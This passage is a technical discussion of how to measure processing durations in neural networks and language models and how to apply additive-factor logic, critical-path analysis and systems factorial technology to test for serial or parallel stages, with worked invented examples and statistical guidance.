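*The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, by Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev, describes a network of fixed depth whose response times vary. The connection strengths in RTNet's eight layers follow probability distributions instead of having fixed values. To classify a handwritten digit, RTNet draws a random set of strengths, runs the image through the network and gets a score for each possible digit. It repeats this with the same image and a new set of strengths each time, adding up the scores until the total for one digit reaches a threshold. RTNet gives that digit as its answer, and the response time is the number of runs it took.

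Rafiei and colleagues compared RTNet with 60 people who identified the digits 1 to 8 in noisy images. The experiment used 480 images, each shown twice. Half the images were noisier, and the instructions emphasised either speed or accuracy. The researchers trained 60 copies of RTNet and of three other networks: MSDNet, BLNet (a recurrent network) and CNet (whose layers pass on partial results). They adjusted the image noise and the thresholds so that each network was about as accurate as the people.

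| | Copies slower on noisier images | Match to people's times, image by image |
|---|---|---|
| RTNet | 58 of 60 | 79.6% |
| BLNet | 59 of 60 | 64.4% |
| MSDNet | 36 of 60 | 50% |
| CNet | 23 of 60 | 20.3% |

The last column gives the correlation between a network's times and a person's, as a percentage of the correlation between that person's times and the group's. RTNet also matched people in having a long tail of slow responses and in being slower on errors than on correct answers. MSDNet was faster on errors, because most of its errors came from early exits. Part of RTNet's advantage over MSDNet and CNet may be its finer time resolution, since those two networks can produce at most one distinct time per layer or block.

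A good match with people does not make RTNet suitable for finding stages. Suppose that the total for the correct digit must reach 6. Each run adds 0.6 on average with neither factor, and each factor lowers this by 0.1. The answer then takes about 10 runs with neither factor, 12 with one and 15 with both, so the interaction contrast is 1 run. The factors would interact like this even if one affected only the early layers and the other only the late ones. Every run goes through all the layers, so the response time is the sum of repetitions of the same process, not of one early period and one late period.

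The threshold can also interact with difficulty. Raising it from 4 to 6 takes 4 extra runs if each run adds 0.5, but 8 if each adds 0.25. Rafiei and colleagues found this kind of interaction in people. The instruction to be accurate slowed them more on the noisier images. Their analysis was therefore a test of additivity in the human data, although its purpose was to compare people with models and not to find stages.

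RTNet also can't pass an intermediate result, such as a cleaned-up image, from one run to a later one, as most stage models require. Its runs are independent, and only the running totals carry over.

*An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues, 2024) combines a network with accumulation differently. The network processes each image once, and its outputs set the rates at which evidence for each response builds up in a separate model. The predicted response time is the sum of the time this accumulation takes and a "non-decision time" for everything else. The researchers fit the non-decision time to each person, so no property of the image can change it. Every image factor therefore has to act through the accumulation rates, so the model assumes that any two such factors share a stage and can't test whether they do.

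*Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues, 2025) uses random spikes from simulated neurons as the evidence, and its model stops according to how uncertain it still is about the digit. Changing the stopping rule this way doesn't divide the waiting time into stages either.

### The layer at which an answer becomes stable

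An ordinary network runs all its layers for every input, but an experimenter can look for the layer where the answer stops changing. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) defines "prediction depth" for image classifiers. After each layer, a simple classifier labels the image by comparing that layer's output with its outputs for other images. The prediction depth is the first layer from which all these labels match the network's final answer.

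In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measure something similar in language models. They convert the numbers at each layer into probabilities for the next token and calculate how far these are from the final probabilities. A token's settling depth is the first layer where this distance falls below a threshold. The token may not have settled there, because its probabilities can move away again at later layers without changing the settling depth. Prediction depth avoids this problem by requiring agreement at all later layers too.

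Chen and colleagues then calculate the share of tokens that settle in roughly the last 15 percent of layers. This share is a poor measure of duration because, in a 36-layer model, a factor could move every token's settling depth from layer 5 to layer 25 without changing the share. *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) uses other summaries, such as the total uncertainty across all layers or the layer where uncertainty drops most.

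The network takes the same time wherever its answer becomes stable, so none of these measures is its actual processing time. At best, the layer where the answer becomes stable estimates how long the network would have taken if it could have stopped there. Additive effects on this layer would be interesting, but the argument that durations add would not explain them. The experimenter would need another reason to expect successive processes to contribute separate numbers of layers.

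### Reasoning tokens

If a language model restates a problem and then solves it, as in the earlier example, its reasoning token count is the sum of the counts for the two steps. Solving can start whenever restating ends, because the same layers handle every token. In these respects, reasoning tokens are the closest of the available counts to a sum of successive durations. They are also easy to obtain, because many providers report the count even when they hide the text.

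The McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking* describes how Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared reasoning models with people. They timed the people but counted tokens for the models, because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on how much work the problem requires.

The token count ends when the model writes a marker that closes its reasoning, and training affects how soon it does so. In *Settle* (2026), teaching a model when to stop led it to use 40.4 percent fewer tokens than another training method did, with similar accuracy. Many tokens can therefore come from the model checking an answer it has already found. If both factors make the model check more, they share a checking stage, and an interaction there could hide two separate earlier stages. A token limit causes the same problem as the last exit in an early-exit network.

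The number of tokens in a name can also cause an interaction. Suppose a common name is one token long and a rare name is three. If the model writes the name 5 times while solving a problem, rarity adds 10 tokens. If a more complicated problem makes it write the name 10 times, rarity adds 20. The interaction contrast is then 10 tokens, even if the rare name is no harder to reason about. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing names with the same number of tokens.

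### Clock time on shared hardware

Clock time is the only measure that needs no information from inside the network, and it is already in units of time. It can work well on a computer that the experimenter controls. Taylor and colleagues gave their network one image at a time and recorded the system clock. They based their conclusions only on relative differences, because the exact times depend on the hardware. Clock time can still give different results from a count of layers. If a network's later layers take longer to run than its earlier ones, effects that add when measured in layers will not add when measured in milliseconds.

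Commercial language models usually run on shared computers that process several requests together in a batch. The size of the batch changes with demand, so other users' requests affect the response time. *TurboSpec* (2024) models the time for one step of such a system, and has to account for the request rate and the number of tokens in the batch. In a looped model, a token may also have to wait for a harder token from someone else's request. Wu and colleagues found that Ouro's tokens could skip about a tenth of their passes, but a batch of 32 tokens could skip only about one percent. If an experimenter put all four cells of a two-by-two design in the same batch, every input might take as long as the slowest one.

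Response time also depends on the model's settings. In *EE-LLM* (2023), an early-exit model took 1.42 seconds to complete a prompt when it ran all its layers, 1.17 seconds with a confidence threshold of 0.8, and 0.89 seconds with a threshold of 0.4. If a provider changed such a setting during an experiment, the times before and after would not be comparable.

Changes in load mostly add noise. If the experimenter sends the inputs in random order and repeats the measurements, busy and quiet periods should be spread evenly across the cells, and the mean differences will be about right. Timing errors that depend on the input are worse, because repetition doesn't remove them. Caching can cause such errors, since a provider may store its results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. If the clear versions of a text share a long opening and the degraded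 versions do not, the clear versions may be faster just because of caching.

Speculative decoding is harder to avoid. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together and keeps the ones that pass. The large model can therefore write several tokens in about the time it normally takes to write one. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains that the time saved depends on how often the large model accepts the draft, which tends to happen more with predictable text. *Cacheback* (2025) drafts from word sequences that have appeared before instead of using a small model, so it works best on repetitive text.

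*Decode Before You Hear* (2026) reports a drafting method that let speech models generate commands to software tools 13.3 times faster but spoken replies only 2.1 times faster. When the models chose tokens more randomly, the speedups were 5.4 and 1.4 times. The speedup can also depend on how many other requests the system is handling. *The Synergy of Speculative Decoding and Batching in Serving Large Language Models* (2023) found that adjusting the length of the drafts as traffic changed was faster than keeping it fixed.

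Drafting can turn a simple effect into an interaction. Suppose that a model writes 100 reasoning tokens for an easy problem and 140 for a hard one. Unusual wording does not change these numbers, but it makes the text less predictable, so each token takes 30 ms instead of 20:

| | Usual wording | Unusual wording |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 2,000 ms | 3,000 ms |
| Hard problem | 2,800 ms | 4,200 ms |

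The contrast is 4,200 − 3,000 − 2,800 + 2,000 = 400 ms. An experimenter might conclude that wording and difficulty affect the same stage of reasoning, when the wording affected only drafting speed.

An outsider often can't tell whether a provider uses speculative decoding. *Inference economics of language models* argues that providers without it would struggle to compete on speed or price, so it is safer to assume that a given provider uses it. Standard speculative decoding doesn't change the probabilities of the tokens a model writes, so it should not affect the average number of reasoning tokens. For a hosted reasoning model, the token count is therefore usually a better measure of duration than elapsed time.

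## Designing the input factors and testing for an interaction

An additive-factor experiment on a network has seven steps:

1. Write down the stages that the task may contain.
2. Choose a factor for each stage that should slow that stage and no other.
3. Make matched inputs for every combination of levels.
4. Check on a few separate inputs that each factor has a clear effect alone.
5. Fix the stopping threshold.
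6. Decide what to do about wrong answers.
7. Run the main experiment and estimate the interaction contrast.

The order matters because an experimenter who has already seen the contrast could, even unintentionally, choose the threshold or error-handling rule that brings it closest to zero.

### Dehaene's number-comparison study

A 1996 experiment by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene is a good model for the first three steps. Adults saw a number and decided whether it was larger or smaller than five. Posner (2005), in *Timing the Brain*, describes the four stages that Dehaene proposed and the variable he used for each:

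| Suspected stage | Variable |
|---|---|
| Identifying the number | Digit or word ("3" or "three") |
| Comparing it with five | Far from five or close to it (nine or six) |
| Selecting a response | Dominant or non-dominant hand |
| Checking for errors | Right or wrong answer |

The effects of notation, distance and responding hand on response time were additive, as expected if each factor slows a different stage. Errors are a weaker choice of factor because the experimenter cannot control which trials a person gets wrong, as they can the numbers and the responding hand. The trials with errors may also differ from the rest in other ways.

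Dehaene also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. According to *Electrophysiological evidence for notation independence in numerical processing*, the effect of distance on this activity began about 175 ms after a digit appeared and about 190 ms after a word. This fits the idea that people identify the number before they compare it. Additive response times can't show the order of these steps by themselves.

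Pinel, Dehaene and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2001, in which nine people compared numbers with 65. *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules* (Sternberg, 2003) reports that people took 204 ms longer to respond to number names (in French, such as "soixante-huit") than to digits, and 159 ms longer to respond to the numbers closest to 65 than to the furthest. The effect of closeness differed by only 4 ms between the two notations.

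Sternberg calls this interaction negligible, but its standard error was 20 ms. With nine people, that gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about −42 to 50 ms, so the true interaction could be almost a third as large as the effect of closeness. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a large interaction than against a moderate one, although the standard error may be too high because the analysis did not remove the effects of the order in which people did the conditions.

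Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, varied notation, distance and the number of taps needed to answer. Their first experiment had no condition that combined words with two taps, so it could not show whether notation and taps interact. They then tested a new group on every combination. The second tap added 249 ms and a smaller distance added 41 ms. No interaction was significant, which Sigman and Dehaene took as support for three successive stages.

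Ideally, a factor makes an operation take longer without replacing it with another. Notation may not meet this condition. In the 2001 experiment, some brain regions were more active for words and others for digits, so people may identify words and digits by different processes. Sternberg points out that even if they do, there is still evidence for a separate comparison process. But researchers could not tell from response times in such a simple experiment that one identification process had replaced another.

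### Matched inputs for a network

The following design and all its results are invented. A recurrent network receives two two-digit numbers and must indicate the larger one. The experimenter suspects that it first converts each number into a quantity, then compares the quantities. Notation should affect the conversion, because the network saw fewer number words than digits in training, and closeness should affect the comparison. A simple neural network described by the neuroscientist Brian Butterworth, like people, tends to respond more slowly when two numbers are closer together.

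The duration measure is settling cycles, the number of updates before the network's confidence in one answer reaches a threshold. The inputs come in sets of four, such as this one:

| | Far apart | Close together |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 43, 76 | 58, 61 |
| Words | forty-three, seventy-six | fifty-eight, sixty-one |

The matching rules out several other explanations for a difference in settling cycles:

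- Both pairs add up to 119. People take longer to compare larger numbers, and so does Butterworth's network, so the close pairs should not also be larger on average.
- Every number consists of two symbols in either notation, as long as the network receives a whole digit or a whole word at a time. Words are therefore not slower just because they are longer.
- The tens differ in every pair, so the network never needs the second symbol. If a close pair were 52 and 58, the network would have to go on to compare the units, an operation that the far pairs don't require.

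The experimenter makes 40 sets, or 160 inputs, and puts the larger number first in half of them. In a pilot with a few other sets, changing digits to words adds about 8 cycles for far pairs, and using closer numbers adds about 5 cycles for digits. Both effects are large enough to justify the main experiment. If closeness had added only half a cycle, the experimenter should have looked for a stronger factor.

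### Speed and accuracy

A network with a low stopping threshold answers sooner but makes more mistakes, so response times are hard to interpret without error rates. Suppose that close pairs in words need 25 cycles for a reliable answer, but overconfidence makes the network stop after 21. If the other three cells take 12, 17 and 20 cycles, the contrast is 21 − 17 − 20 + 12 = −4, whereas 25 cycles would have given 0. The experimenter might infer a shared stage when the network had only stopped too soon in the hardest cell. Error rates of 15 percent in that cell and 2 percent in the other three would reveal the problem.

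The best remedy is to raise the threshold, keeping it the same for all four cells, until errors are rare in every cell. If each cell had its own threshold to equalise accuracy, part of the extra time in the harder cells would come from the experimenter's settings. Repeating the analysis at two or three other thresholds chosen in advance is also worthwhile. As the example of RTNet showed, a higher threshold can add more time for harder inputs, so effects that add at one threshold may interact at another.

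The network may give some wrong answers even with a high threshold. Experimenters usually analyse only correct responses, but removing individual inputs would undo the matching, since each cell would contain a different selection of numbers. It is safer to remove the whole set if the network gets any of its four inputs wrong. The remaining sets may be easier than average, so the experimenter should report how many were removed and which cells the errors came from. Inputs for which the network reaches its maximum number of updates without settling should be treated in the same way as wrong answers.

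There is less reason to discard slow responses. Sigman and Dehaene excluded responses slower than 1,200 ms, which makes sense for people because their attention can wander, but a network with fixed connections has no such lapses. A cut-off would remove the most inputs from the slowest cell, which would lower its mean and push the contrast below zero.

Stage models predict additive means but not necessarily additive medians, as Sigman and Dehaene note, so using medians is not a safe way around the problem. Suppose that a response takes 400 ms and that each factor independently adds 90 ms on a third of trials. The mean is 400 ms with neither factor, 430 ms with one and 460 ms with both, so the effects add. The median is 400 ms with neither factor and stays at 400 ms with one, because most trials still have no delay. With both factors, five trials in nine have at least one delay, so the median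 rises to 490 ms. The medians therefore give a contrast of 90 ms, even though the contrast for the means is zero.

### Estimating the interaction

Suppose that the network answers all 160 inputs correctly, with these mean numbers of settling cycles:

| | Far apart | Close together |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 12.0 | 17.0 |
| Words | 20.0 | 25.4 |

Words take 8.0 more cycles than digits for far pairs and 8.4 more for close pairs, so the main effect of notation is the average, 8.2 cycles. Closeness adds 5.0 cycles for digits and 5.4 for words, so the main effect of closeness is 5.2 cycles. The interaction contrast is 25.4 − 17.0 − 20.0 + 12.0 = 0.4 cycles.

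To measure the precision of this estimate, the experimenter calculates a contrast for each set. If the four inputs in the set shown earlier took 11, 17, 19 and 27 cycles, its contrast would be 27 − 17 − 19 + 11 = 2. The 40 contrasts have a mean of 0.4 and, say, a standard deviation of 3.0. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of sets, 3.0/√40 = 0.47. For 40 sets, the 95 percent confidence interval extends 2.02 standard errors on either side of the mean, from −0.6 to 1.4 cycles.

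The main effects need intervals too. If their standard deviations across the sets were 4.0 for notation and 3.5 for closeness, the intervals would be 6.9 to 9.5 and 4.1 to 6.3 cycles, both well above zero.

Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many inputs if the four cells are equally variable and unrelated, because the standard error of the interaction contrast is then twice that of a main effect. An experiment large enough to show that both factors matter may therefore be much too small to show that their effects are additive.

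### Evidence that the effects add

The confidence interval for the contrast includes zero, so the interaction is not significant, but non-significance does not show that the effects add. With only 4 sets and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would have been −4.4 to 5.2 cycles. The interaction would still have been non-significant, but the data would have been compatible with an interaction as large as the effect of closeness. Sternberg warned in 2001 against concluding by default that an effect is absent when the data are merely imprecise.

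An equivalence test requires evidence for additivity instead of assuming it by default. The experimenter sets bounds in advance on how big an interaction can be and still be too small to matter, and concludes that the effects are approximately additive only if the data rule out an interaction outside those bounds. Sternberg suggested borrowing the test from medicine, where researchers use it to show that two drugs are equivalent. He noted that people may disagree about where to set the bounds.

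A rival explanation can help to set the bounds. In the invented experiment, closeness might slow the network by a fixed proportion instead of a fixed amount. Closeness raises the time for digits from 12 to 17 cycles, a factor of 1.42. The same factor would raise the time for words from 20 to 28.3 cycles, and the contrast would be 3.3 cycles. Bounds of −1 and 1 cycle would exclude this explanation, because 3.3 is well outside them.

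The usual form of the test, at the 5 percent level, requires the 90 percent confidence interval to lie within the bounds. With 40 sets the interval is −0.4 to 1.2, so the test fails, and the experimenter can't yet conclude that the effects are additive to within one cycle. Suppose a new experiment with 160 sets gives a contrast of 0.3 and the same standard deviation. The interval is then −0.1 to 0.7, and the test succeeds. If the true contrast is zero, about 80 sets are enough for an 80 percent chance of success.

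A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Here, the first hypothesis is that the true contrast is exactly zero. The second must specify how likely different contrasts are, for example with a normal distribution that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 cycles. The observed contrast of 0.4 in the 40 sets is about 4.5 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, which is moderate evidence for additivity.

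But if the second hypothesis predicts smaller interactions, with a standard deviation of 1 cycle, the Bayes factor falls to about 1.7, which is very weak evidence. The data therefore count against large interactions but not small ones. The experimenter should choose the second hypothesis before seeing the results, ideally from a specific rival explanation, and report how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

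### More than two levels

Two levels of a factor can happen to give additive effects when other levels would not. Stafford and Gurney simulated a task in which people name the colour of a printed word, and varied how strong the colour was. Sternberg listed the extra time the model took when the word named a different colour, compared with a neutral word, in arbitrary units:

| Colour strength | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
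|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time | 1.77 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.47 |

The five numbers fall and then rise. If the effects were additive, as Stafford and Gurney had described them, all five should be the same. An experimenter who had tested only strengths of 0.4 and 0.8 would have found 1.10 and 1.12 and might well have agreed that the effects were additive.

In the number task, the experimenter could use gaps of about 5, 20, 35 and 50 between the numbers and calculate the effect of notation at each gap. If the effects of gap and notation add, a plot of the four values should be flat. A steady rise or fall would suggest an interaction, even if no two neighbouring values differed significantly.

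Extra levels also help the experimenter check that the network uses the same operations at every level. Suppose that notation adds 8 cycles at the three larger gaps between the numbers but 14 at the smallest. The network may be using an additional operation for very close numbers, and the experimenter can examine that level separately. With only the largest and smallest gaps, this would have looked like an ordinary interaction.

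### Inputs as the sampling unit

The confidence intervals above treat each set of inputs as one observation because repeated runs of a deterministic network are identical. Running all 160 inputs 1,000 times would produce 160,000 numbers but no more information than running them once.

A statistics program that treated every run as independent would divide the standard error by √1,000, or about 32. The interval for the contrast, −0.6 to 1.4 cycles, would shrink to about 0.37 to 0.43. The experimenter would then report a small but highly significant interaction, which might disappear with 40 other sets of numbers. The uncertainty is about how the network treats inputs the experimenter did not try, and only testing more inputs can reduce it.

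Near-copies of an input add little independent evidence. A hundred rewordings of one arithmetic problem are closer to one observation than to a hundred, so the experimenter can average the contrasts from all versions of a problem and count the average as one observation.

Repeated runs are useful when the network has some randomness, as a language model does when it picks each token by chance. Suppose that the true contrast has a standard deviation of 3 across sets, and that chance adds a standard deviation of 6 to the contrast from a single run. With n sets and r runs of each, the standard error is √((3² + 6²/r)/n):

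| Sets | Runs of each input | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.56 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.34 |

The last two rows require the same amount of computing, but new sets reduce the standard error more than repeated runs do. With 40 sets, no number of repetitions could bring the standard error below 0.47. If experimenters repeat inputs, they should average the runs of each input before the analysis.

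All of this applies to a single trained network. To make a claim about every network of the same design, the experimenter needs several copies, each trained from a different random starting point, because two copies may solve the task differently. The copies are then like the participants in a psychology experiment. The experimenter calculates one contrast for each copy and checks how much the contrasts vary. Testing more inputs can't make up for having too few copies.

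### Choosing the scale

As the word example showed, taking logarithms can make additive effects interact. It can also make an interaction disappear. These two sets of invented times differ only when both factors are slow:

| | Neither slow | First slow | Second slow | Both slow | Contrast in ms | Contrast in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 400 | 500 | 800 | 900 | 0 | −0.046 |
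| Effects multiply | 400 | 500 | 800 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

In the first row, the first factor always adds 100 ms. The base-10 logarithms of the four times are 2.602, 2.699, 2.903 and 2.954, and their contrast is −0.046, so the factors interact on the logarithmic scale. In the second row, the first factor always multiplies the time by 1.25. This produces an interaction of 100 ms, which disappears after taking logarithms because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

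Researchers often take logarithms of response times to reduce the influence of a few very slow responses. In an additive-factor experiment, this can create or remove an interaction between the factors. The experimenter therefore has to choose and justify the scale before seeing the results.

Changing from one duration measure to another can create or remove an interaction, just as taking a logarithm can. For example, a language model attends to all the earlier tokens when it generates a new one, so later tokens can take longer. Suppose that generating n tokens takes 10n + 0.01n² ms. If a model generates 100 tokens with neither factor, 200 with the first, 300 with the second and 400 with both, the effects on the token count add. The times are 1,100, 2,400, 3,900 and 5,600 ms, so the interaction contrast is 400 ms. If each token took the same time, the effects would add in both measures.

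Sometimes we have good reason to expect effects to multiply. Suppose a harder problem doubles the number of steps in a model's reasoning, and an instruction to explain everything doubles the number of tokens in each step. The token count is the number of steps times the average length of a step, so its logarithm would show additive effects. This would be evidence that different processes control the number of steps and their length, but not that one process follows the other, since both affect the reasoning from beginning to end.

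When the experimenter works with averages, multiplication also requires that the two quantities be uncorrelated. Otherwise, as Sternberg notes, the mean of their product does not equal the product of their means. If problems with more steps also tend to have longer steps, the average token counts may not follow the multiplicative pattern even though the count for each problem does.

For the recurrent network in the example, settling cycles are a reasonable unit because the comparison can start whenever the conversion ends. Every update does the same calculations, so total time on a dedicated computer is roughly proportional to the number of cycles, and effects that add when measured in cycles also add when measured in time, and vice versa.

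## Telling serial from parallel processing

Processes that run one after another, or in series, produce additive effects. Processes that run side by side, or in parallel, usually produce an interaction, and its sign depends on what the response has to wait for. Let process A take 100 ms, or 150 ms when its factor slows it, and let process B take 120 or 180 ms:

| Arrangement | Neither slow | A slow | B slow | Both slow | Interaction contrast |
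|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In series | 220 | 270 | 280 | 330 | 0 |
| In parallel, both must finish | 120 | 150 | 180 | 180 | −30 |
| In parallel, the first to finish is enough | 100 | 120 | 100 | 150 | 30 |

If A and B run in parallel and both must finish before the response, the slower one sets the response time. When A takes 100 ms and B takes 120 ms, slowing A by 50 ms delays the response by only 30 ms, because the response already had to wait 120 ms for B. If B is slow, slowing A makes no difference. If the response needs only one of them to finish, slowing one process delays the response more when the other is slow too. Slowing A adds 20 ms if B is fast and 50 ms if B is slow. Slowing B adds nothing if A is fast and 30 ms if A is slow.

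The two parallel contrasts are equal and opposite because the earlier and later finishing times always sum to A + B, and the contrast for A + B is zero.

Parallel processes can still give additive means if different inputs have different bottlenecks. Suppose that both processes must finish, but A always finishes last for half the inputs, taking 200 or 250 ms, and B always finishes last for the other half, taking 200 or 260 ms. The four means are 200, 225, 230 and 255 ms, and the contrast is zero. An experimenter who can present each input in all four versions would notice that no input's response time depends on both factors.

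### Critical paths

Many tasks combine serial and parallel processing. Schweickert (1978), in *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method*, analysed such tasks with a technique for scheduling projects. Each process starts as soon as all the processes it depends on have ended. The response time is set by the critical path, the chain of dependent processes that takes longest. A process off this path has slack, the amount by which it can lengthen without delaying the response.

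In an earlier example, a person read a word and then looked it up while a third process ran for 470 ms. If reading and look-up take 200 ms each, the look-up ends 70 ms before the third process, so each has 70 ms of slack. Suppose faint print adds 100 ms to the reading and a rare word adds 120 ms to the look-up. The response times are then 470 ms with neither delay, 500 ms with faint print, 520 ms with a rare word and 620 ms with both, so the contrast is 70 ms.

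Longer delays help identify the arrangement. With delays of 200 and 300 ms, the times are 470, 600, 700 and 900 ms, and the contrast is still 70 ms. Schweickert proved that, for two processes in sequence, the contrast becomes constant once both delays are long enough, and he called this constant the coupled slack. If two processes are in parallel and both must finish, the combined delay is the larger of the two separate delays, so the contrast becomes more negative as the delays grow.

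Short delays can make serial processes look parallel. Suppose that processes A and B take 100 ms each, and C and D take 200 ms each. A and C start together, B starts when both have ended, D starts when A ends, and the response waits for all four. The response time is 300 ms. Adding 50 ms to A, to B, or to each of them raises it to 350 ms, just as it would if A and B ran in parallel. Delays of 200 ms show that A and B are serial, because either delay alone gives 500 ms but both together give 600 ms.

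The method only partly recovers the order of the processes. The coupled slack is the same whichever process comes first, so two factors can show that one process follows the other but not which comes first. A third factor can identify the process in the middle. Suppose the contrasts are 40 ms for reading and look-up, 30 ms for look-up and response selection, and 20 ms for reading and response selection. If the delays are long enough, the combined delay from all three factors exceeds the sum of the separate delays by the sum of the two contrasts between neighbouring processes. An excess of 70 ms would equal 40 + 30, the two contrasts that involve look-up, so look-up would be in the middle. The sequence could still run in either direction. Schweickert showed that a time measured at a second point, such as another response, can often determine the direction. If all the processes are strictly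 in series, every contrast is zero and even the middle process cannot be identified.

Schweickert applied the method to an experiment by Greenwald in which people responded to two stimuli at once. He concluded that people make only one decision at a time, except perhaps when each response naturally matches its stimulus. His equations treat durations as fixed. When durations vary, the rule for parallel processes fails for averages, because the average of the larger delay on each trial can exceed the larger of the two average delays.

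Schweickert and colleagues later proved that the arrangement of the processes guarantees additive effects for two of them, whatever their durations, if and only if every path from stimulus to response passes through a point between the two. They define a stage as everything between two such points, so a stage can contain several processes, some of them in parallel. For example, if A and B run in parallel after an encoding process has ended, a factor that slows the encoding will be additive with both of their factors, while A's and B's factors may interact. An experimenter could correctly conclude that A and B belong to one stage, but would be wrong to conclude that they are one process.

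### Whole distributions of response times

Systems factorial technology, which Townsend and Nozawa introduced in 1995, applies the interaction contrast to whole distributions of response times. Harding, Goulet and colleagues (2016), in *Systems Factorial Technology Explained to Humans*, set out the procedure. For each of the four cells, the experimenter calculates the survivor function S(t), the proportion of responses that take longer than t. The survivor interaction contrast is then

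SIC(t) = S(both slow) − S(A slow) − S(B slow) + S(neither slow)

with all four functions evaluated at the same time t.

In the example where both parallel processes must finish, the times were 120, 150, 180 and 180 ms. At 130 ms, only the response with neither factor slow has arrived, so the contrast is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. It has this value from 120 to 150 ms and is zero at all other times. The area between the curve and zero is therefore −1 × 30 = −30 ms, the same as the contrast for the means. The two always agree, because a mean response time equals the area under its survivor function. The shape of the curve adds information that the area leaves out:

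| Arrangement | Shape of the curve | Contrast for the means |
|---|---|---|
| In series, both must finish | Negative, then positive, with equal areas | Zero |
| In series, one is enough | Flat at zero | Zero |
| In parallel, both must finish | Negative | Negative |
| In parallel, one is enough | Positive | Positive |
| Coactive | Slightly negative, then more strongly positive | Positive |

In the second arrangement, only one of the two processes runs on each trial, as in the alternate pathways described earlier. A flat curve is then equivalent to passing the mixture test. Parallel processes with different bottlenecks for different inputs also give a flat curve, so a flat curve does not prove the processes are in series. Coactive processes add to a single total, and the response comes when the total reaches a threshold. The invented times for RTNet, the network that adds up scores from repeated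 runs, follow this pattern. They were 10, 12, 12 and 15 runs, so the curve is −1 for two runs and then 1 for the next three.

The signatures depend on each factor ordering the distributions, which means that the survivor function must be at least as high at every time t when the factor is slow as when it is fast. A higher mean is not enough. Suppose that A takes 100 ms when fast and is equally likely to take 50 or 250 ms when slow, while B takes 20 ms when fast and 180 ms when slow. If both must finish, the curve is positive between 50 and 100 ms and negative between 100 and 180 ms, which matches the signature of none of the five arrangements. Zhang, Yang and Kujala (2018) note in *Testing Selective Influence Directly Using Trackball Movement Tasks* that ordered distributions are necessary for selective influence but not sufficient. A factor that slowed both processes would also order the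 distributions.

In most cases the durations must also be independent. Eidels, Houpt and colleagues studied parallel processes that help or hinder each other in *Nice Guys Finish Fast and Bad Guys Finish Last*, which Harding and colleagues cite as showing that such dependence can make one arrangement look like another. Correlation from an outside source, such as attention, is less of a problem, and a proof by Zhang and Dzhafarov shows why. If we hold every random influence fixed, the durations become plain numbers, as in the first table. For two parallel processes, the curve then never changes sign, and averaging over the random influences can't change its sign either. The proof assumes that the slow level doesn't shorten a process under any of those influences.

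In a deterministic network, the input takes the place of the random influences. If the experimenter can make four versions of the same input, the contrast for each input is informative by itself. It should be zero for every input if the processes run in series, and never positive if they run in parallel and both must finish.

Any curve can look flat in a small experiment. The usual statistical test checks separately whether the curve rises above zero and whether it falls below, and with so little data both results may be non-significant.

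Systems factorial technology can also mislead when applied to a neural network. Harding and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Tremblay and colleagues on a network that recalls stored patterns. Its units all update together repeatedly until their activity stabilises, and the number of updates served as the response time. The curve resembled that of two processes in series, although the units work in parallel. Harding and colleagues take this as a warning against using the method on unusual kinds of processing. The network is serial in the sense that its updates follow one another, but that does not mean one factor's process ends before the other's begins.

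### Serial and parallel models with the same times

In Sternberg's memory experiment, each additional digit added about 38 ms to the mean response time. He explained this by proposing that people compare the digits one at a time. A parallel model can predict the same increase if people compare all the memorised digits at once but divide a fixed processing capacity among them. With one digit, the comparison takes 38 ms. With four digits, each comparison runs at a quarter of the speed, so all four end after 152 ms, the same time that four successive comparisons of 38 ms would take.

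Zhang, Liu and Townsend (2018), in *A Theoretical Study of Process Dependence for Critical Statistics*, point out that researchers still sometimes treat a linear increase as proof of serial processing. They also describe a case in which the whole distributions are the same. In McGill's 1963 model of recall, a person naming members of a category draws one item at a time from memory, at random, and names it if it is new. If there are four items and a draw takes 3 seconds on average, the average waits for the four items are 3, 4, 6 and 12 seconds, because later draws often repeat an earlier item.

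Now suppose the person searches for all four items at once, and each search independently takes an average of 12 seconds. If the search times follow an exponential distribution (the chance of finishing in the next moment is always the same), the average waits are again 3, 4, 6 and 12 seconds. The two models are mathematically identical, so no amount of data on these waits could tell them apart.

Processing stages normally run in a fixed order. A parallel model can't exactly mimic a serial model with a fixed order, but it can come arbitrarily close, according to *A Theoretical Study of Process Dependence for Standard Two-Process Serial Models* (Zhang, Liu and Townsend, 2017).

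Crossing two factors often distinguishes serial from parallel processing, but it can fail when the processes share capacity. Suppose A and B run in parallel on one processor that divides its time equally between them until one ends, then gives all its time to the other. With the durations from the first table, A needs 100 ms of processing and B needs 120. A ends after 200 ms and B needs another 20 ms alone, so both are done after 220 ms. The other three cells give 270, 280 and 330 ms. All four times are identical to those from serial processing, and so are the survivor curves. Selective influence fails here because B's finishing time depends on how much work A has to do, but the response times do not reveal this.

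### People and models searching an image

*Distributional signatures of computation* (van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of visual search with people, and mean times also failed to separate these models. The task was to find a 49-pixel black and white emoticon among random black and white pixels, in images of 400 to almost 320,000 pixels. The researchers subtracted the time people took to find a bright pink emoticon in an image of the same size, to remove the time for displaying the image and moving the mouse. Of the 94 people, one completed 1,398 trials and the others averaged 171.

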